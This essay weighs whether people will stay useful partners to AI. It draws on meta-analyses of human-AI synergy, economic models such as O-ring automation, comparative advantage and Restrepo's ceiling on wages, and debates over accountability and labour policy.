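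For a forecast, a split within the 2024 data matters more than the averages. Human-AI pairs beat both partners on tasks where people alone outperformed the AI (*g* = +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone on tasks where it outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). If the same split holds over time, pairs will start to trail the AI once it overtakes the person. The data compare different tasks rather than one task at different dates, but chess and weather forecasting followed roughly this course.

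The averages are also a poor guide to any particular job. In the 2024 analysis, nearly 98% of the variation among results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. For tasks that involved creating something, the synergy figure was +0.19, but it came from only 34 results and its confidence interval included zero.

The 2026 update also has weaknesses. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and people checked 30 papers at each stage. The few experiments that tested the AI alone may not be typical. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, so the models it covers are older than the ones people now use. It also picks the better partner after seeing both scores, so chance slightly inflates that partner's score and makes synergy look slightly worse than it is.

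### Dividing the work and learning from mistakes

In most of the 2024 experiments, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and then the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that the pair would do better if each partner handled only its stronger parts, but only three experiments had set such a division in advance. The 2026 update found more synergy where the partners divided the work. If dividing the work made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about 3% of the time, and the researchers also tested several other features. They call the finding exploratory, since experimenters may divide the work mainly on tasks that are easy to divide.

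In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the experiments gave people little chance to become good partners. They re-examined all 74 papers behind the 2024 result. In the typical study, people had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

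Synergy was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers, with synergy of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. This makes sense, because people can learn that a kind of explanation is unreliable only by seeing it lead to wrong answers. But the +0.30 comes from 24 results, and none of the 74 studies varied only the feedback.

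In three experiments with case-by-case data, people learned to follow a better AI when they received useful signals. Copying the AI would raise their scores towards its score, but never above it. American weather forecasters had years of feedback, but by 2012 they still couldn't beat a corrected average of several models at predicting an inch of rain. Feedback probably helps people who have information to add, but it can't supply that information to those who lack it.

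### Abilities that machines lack

The oldest argument that people will stay useful partners is that machines lack some ability the work requires. In 2014 the MIT economist David Autor based his version on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell. Programmers can't write rules for a skill that nobody can describe. Autor therefore expected computers to take over routine work and make people's flexibility, judgement and common sense more valuable. He knew that machine learning might get round the problem but thought the remaining difficulties were immense.

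In their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*, the University of Toronto economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb treated AI as a cheap source of predictions, which people would combine with *judgement*, meaning a decision about how much each outcome matters. Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain. Someone who minds getting wet five times as much as carrying an umbrella should take one, because 0.3 × 5 is more than 1, but someone who minds getting wet only twice as much should not. As predictions get cheaper, people can make more decisions this way, so they need more judgement.

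In 2002, Langlois proposed a third reason people would stay useful, their ability to cope with variety. Fast, rigid systems need predictable inputs, so firms surround them with people who put varied information into a standard form. For example, a professor reads an essay and gives the registrar a letter grade. Langlois added that narrow machines would remain the economical choice, whatever AI research achieved.

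All three described the machines of their time well. But the forecast that people will stay useful partners depends on what machines will still lack later, and predictions about that have a poor record. Machines learned much tacit knowledge from examples, without anyone describing it, just as they did in translation. Langlois's forecast has failed for desk work, where companies now sell one general model to grade essays, write code and translate. The argument about judgement has held up better, but *Prediction Machines* accepted that a machine could learn to predict people's judgement by watching enough of their choices. Anthropic's test of researchers' wrong turns suggests that some of this is happening.

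Some judgement has to come from people, because only they know what they want. But if they only state their wishes, they are like a tailor's customers, who say what to make but don't help sew it. That is a much smaller role than the one Licklider described.

Lists of missing abilities also go out of date quickly. In July 2026 Margondai and colleagues named five areas in which people kept an advantage: long tasks that demand high reliability, unfamiliar problems, knowing when one is wrong, learning from few examples, and physical work. For unfamiliar problems, their main evidence was ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people solved in 62% of attempts. The best AI systems scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head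 Gets Dumb*.

Physical work is the most convincing item left on the list. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. In the 1960 essay that Langlois discusses, Simon thought machines were much further from replacing people's eyes, hands and legs than from replacing their problem-solving. His dates for both were wrong, but so far he has been right about which would take longer.

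### The value of the last human task

Another argument is that as machines take over most of a job, the part left to people becomes more valuable. This argument doesn't depend on machines permanently lacking some ability. The idea comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who in 1993 named a model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In such a model, the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, so one badly done task ruins the product however well the others are done.

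Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, applied this to a worker with a fixed amount of time. Take a legal service with five tasks, worth $100,000 if all five are done perfectly. A lawyer who does each at 90% quality produces 0.9⁵, or 59%, of that value, which is about $59,000. If AI takes over four of the tasks at the same 90% quality, the lawyer can spend all their time on the fifth and raise it to 99%. The service is then worth about $65,000, even though the AI does its four tasks no better than the lawyer did.

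The table shows how the lawyer's contribution changes as the AI improves. That contribution is the value when the lawyer does the fifth task at 99% minus the value when the AI does all five.

| AI's quality on four tasks | AI's quality on the fifth | Value with lawyer | Value with AI alone | Lawyer adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | $65,000 | $33,000 | $32,000 |
| 99% | 50% | $95,000 | $48,000 | $47,000 |
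| 99% | 95% | $95,000 | $91,000 | $4,000 |
| 99% | 99% | $95,000 | $95,000 | $0 |

Better AI raises the lawyer's contribution by almost half, as long as the AI improves only at the other tasks. Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) quotes Gans and Goldfarb's conclusion that labour income can rise under partial automation for this reason. They add that when tasks depend on one another in this way, forecasts that average each task's exposure to AI will overstate job losses.

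This argument about results is a good one while automation is only partly complete, because the person does make the service better. But the last two rows show that it is weak evidence about how automation will end. The $47,000 the lawyer adds is also the most a firm would pay for software that did the fifth task equally well, so the reward for automating that task grows with the lawyer's value.

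Even if the work left to people becomes more valuable, it may not support as many jobs. In May 2026 Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. Gans asks in *The Last Ten Per Cent* when that would be true. If lawyers need only a tenth of the time per case, the profession stays the same size only if clients bring ten times as many cases or lawyers spend much longer on the human part of each one. Lower prices and better service may bring in some of that work.

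Pay depends on which tasks AI leaves to people. Gans describes an accounting clerk who loses the routine bookkeeping to AI and keeps the difficult exceptions. Fewer people can do that job, so its wage may rise while employment falls. If AI takes the difficult part instead, more people can do what is left, so the wage may fall while employment rises.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models what happens to labour income as the tasks that need people disappear. In its main case, labour income near full automation is proportional to the share of tasks that still need people multiplied by a term for those tasks' productivity. Income falls to zero if the share shrinks faster than the productivity term grows. If the share halves every year, the productivity term has to double every year to keep income level. The O-ring effect can therefore support incomes only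 while productivity in the remaining tasks grows fast enough to offset their shrinking share.

### Simon's arithmetic

Simon's argument about bookkeepers and stenographers relies on *comparative advantage*, the principle that a producer should specialise in what it does relatively best, even if someone else does everything better. His 1960 essay also used the example of executives. If a computer is 100 times faster than an executive at investment decisions but only 10 times faster at handling employees' grievances, the executive has a comparative advantage in handling grievances.

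Suppose an executive takes an hour to handle one grievance or make one investment decision, while a computer can handle ten grievances or make 100 investment decisions in that time. If the computer handles ten grievances, the firm gives up 100 investment decisions, but if executives handle them, it gives up only ten. The firm therefore gets 90 more decisions by leaving the grievances to people, even though the computer is better at both tasks.

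The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the firm is short of computer time. If the computer would otherwise be idle for that hour, giving it the grievances takes no time from other work. If the firm can rent a second computer for $50 an hour, it has no reason to pay an executive more than $5 an hour for grievances, since the computer gets through ten times as many. If the rent falls to $1, the most the firm has reason to pay falls to ten cents. Comparative advantage implies that people are worth hiring at some wage, but not that anyone could live on it. Martin Ford, a writer on automation, made a related objection in *Comparative Advantage v. Machines*, pointing out that owners can replicate machines on demand.

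The principle can even fail to identify the right tasks. In *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a series of steps in which AI can run several adjacent steps as a chain. If a person would do the middle step of three two minutes faster than the AI, but handing the work over and back takes five minutes, a sensible firm would give the AI all three steps.

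### Would wages rise?

In his 1965 book, Simon also argued that wages would normally rise with automation. Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) sets out the model, which two other economists had just rediscovered without knowing of it. The economy makes one good, which people can consume or use as capital. Making a unit takes *a* units of labour at wage *w* and *b* units of capital, each costing 1 + *r*, where *r* is the interest rate. Competition pushes the cost of a unit down to its price, 1:

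*wa* + (1 + *r*)*b* = 1

If a new method reduces *a* or *b* and the interest rate stays the same, *w* has to rise to restore the balance. The table applies the equation to some made-up methods.

| Method | Labour (*a*) | Capital (*b*) | Interest rate | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.90 |
| Saves labour | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10% | 1.13 |
| Saves capital | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10% | 1.12 |
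| Replaces labour with capital | 0.3 | 0.6 | 10% | 1.13 |
| The same, with capital scarce | 0.3 | 0.6 | 30% | 0.73 |

The last row is the exception Simon allowed. If firms all want more capital and savers don't provide it, interest rates rise and wages can fall. In a comment on the Digitopoly post, the economist Ben Moll wrote that he and two colleagues, including Pascual Restrepo, had found that the result fails if they assume capital flows in less freely.

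Workers gain in this model because labour is the only input nobody can make more of. A machine that needs no worker removes that advantage. Suppose a fully automatic method needs 0.8 units of capital and no labour. Its owners can always earn 25%, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, so nobody will lend for less. With the method that replaces labour with capital, the wage is then 0.83, lower than at the start, and it stays there however much capital people accumulate.

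Simon did not expect technology to reduce employment. In a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, he wrote that economic institutions, not technology, determine the level of employment, and pointed out that American unemployment was under 4% after half a century of rapid technical progress. He was right about employment for decades, but too optimistic about incomes. He expected them to double every 20 years, or grow by about 3.5% a year, but American income per person has grown by closer to 2% a year after inflation.

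### Restrepo's ceiling on wages

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what people would earn if AI could do all economically valuable work and computing power kept growing without limit. He distinguishes *bottleneck* work, such as energy production, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, such as crafts or hospitality, which can stay at a fixed level.

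He concludes that machines would eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work, though people could do some of it alongside them. If one bottleneck task were left to people alone, its output would stay nearly fixed while everything else grew. That would hold back the whole economy, so moving some computing power to the task would be well worthwhile. People and machines would specialise completely, as in the textbook example of comparative advantage, only if neither side were big enough to do both kinds of work.

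A worker's wage would be capped at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work:

wage ≤ value of one unit of computing × units needed to replace the worker

In Restrepo's model, this value settles at a constant, so wages stop rising while the economy keeps growing. Let *H* be the computing power needed to replace all human work and *Q* the computing power that exists. People's share of total income can't exceed *H*/(*Q* + *H*), which is 50% when *Q* equals *H* and 1% when *Q* is 99 times *H*.

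By Restrepo's own figures, the ceiling could be a long way off. He gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and about 10²¹ for all the world's computers. Eight billion brains would therefore have at least 80,000 times the computers' total. At the pace he reports for 1980 to 2007, a thousandfold increase in 27 years, computers would take about 44 years to catch up. But AI companies have been adding computing power faster than that. AI may also need much less of it than a brain does, since a phone running a chess engine can beat any grandmaster.

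Despite the ceiling, Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AI. If they didn't, some of them could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. He admits that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for scarce resources such as land or energy.

In *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less sure that workers would gain. They point out that today's economy is already partly automated, so a comparison with an economy that has no automation may not show whether workers gain from here on. They also worry that the owners of AI could use their wealth to gain political power and stop paying workers what their work is worth.

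Their other doubt supports Simon's view, at least for a while. Annual improvement in ordinary processors fell from 52% around the turn of the century to 4% by 2015–2018, though AI chips have kept improving for longer. If computing stays expensive, people will remain cheaper for some work that machines can do. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that this could last for decades in some jobs that involve visual inspection. They also argued that AI might need enormously more computing power to match people on ARC-AGI-2, where the best score was then 16%, but that example no longer supports their argument.

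None of this shows that people would improve the result. Simon's executive handles grievances because the computer is more useful on other work, and the employees might well have preferred the computer. Comparative advantage is a reason to expect that people will still have jobs, and Restrepo's reply is mainly about what those jobs would pay.

### Wanting a human, or requiring one

Sometimes a human is part of what people are paying for. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom people watch for their struggle and achievement. Professional chess players still have an audience, although nobody thinks they play better than the engines. This is the most secure form of durable complementarity, because no improvement in machines can make the person unnecessary.

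It is doubtful that what holds for sport also holds for ordinary services. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, is always available and never tires, and asks whether patients would still insist on a human. He asks the same about parents of a sick child. He suspects that enough computing power can make up for a missing human touch. That seems more likely for a diagnosis than for a bedside visit, where the patient may value that someone chose to come. Nobody can settle this by argument, but companies could test it by offering both human and AI services at their true cost and counting how many people pay extra for the human.

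The preference may also weaken before the job is automated. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) models workers who find their job less meaningful once they know a machine could do it. Employers then have to pay them more, which makes the machine more attractive. A developer can profit from this by demonstrating a machine in public before selling it.

Other people keep their role because someone has to be accountable for the decision. A slide attributed to a 1979 IBM training course reads, "A computer can never be held accountable." A court can fine or imprison a doctor, and that threat gives the doctor a reason to be careful. Voters can remove an official. Many people think a human should make decisions such as sentencing or going to war, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes, because they believe that authority belongs to people.

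This claim is about who ought to decide, so evidence about accuracy can't refute it, but the claim doesn't establish that the human decides well either. In 2022 the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies require. The policies can then make a bad algorithm look acceptable. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an overseer a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact, because the overseer takes the blame for a system they barely control.

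Liability is a weaker reason than authority to keep people involved, because companies can accept it. The firm behind the retina-screening program approved in 2018, for example, accepts responsibility for the program's diagnoses. The rules that protect radiologists' jobs are also easier to change than people's reasons for watching sport.

### Steering AI towards workers

Some economists think that whether people remain useful partners is partly a matter of choice. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson argued that researchers, companies and governments put too much effort into machines that imitate people. Such machines replace workers, who then lose bargaining power. He asked readers to imagine that an inventor had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of pottery, tunics and free time, but no vaccines or aircraft. In his view, most gains since then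 have come from doing new things, and machines that extend people's abilities are more likely to produce such gains.

In 2023, Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, all at MIT, proposed policies based on a similar view. They wanted governments to fund research on AI that complements workers, build up their own AI expertise, give workers more say in how employers use AI, and stop taxing labour more heavily than machines. Acemoglu and two colleagues had estimated that, after the 2017 tax cuts, the US taxed labour at 25% or more and equipment and software at about 5%.

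If these rates worked like a sales tax, a worker who cost $100 before tax would cost the firm $125, and a $115 machine would cost about $121. The firm would buy the machine even though it uses more resources. Equal taxes would prevent that kind of automation, but they wouldn't save the job once the machine cost $80 before tax.

In his lecture slides *LAIbor Economics*, Autor (2026) asks how designers can make AI that helps people acquire and use expertise. In 2024, he suggested that AI could let workers such as nurses make some of the decisions that now require a doctor. The Kenyan trial of clinical officers, one of the few large tests of something like this, did not prove that patients benefited.

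These proposals are hard to score as forecasts because they describe what could happen if governments acted. They are also in some tension with the more confident arguments for complementarity, since governments would not need to change the tax code to keep people useful if people were certain to remain so.

In practice, the same general model can be used to help people or to replace them. A hospital that buys a model to advise its nurses can later let it decide alone. Developers also find it much cheaper to score an AI's own answers than to measure how much it improves a person's, because the second test needs human participants every time. Public money could pay for tests with people, which would at least give developers a reason to improve how well people perform with AI, as well as how well the AI performs alone.
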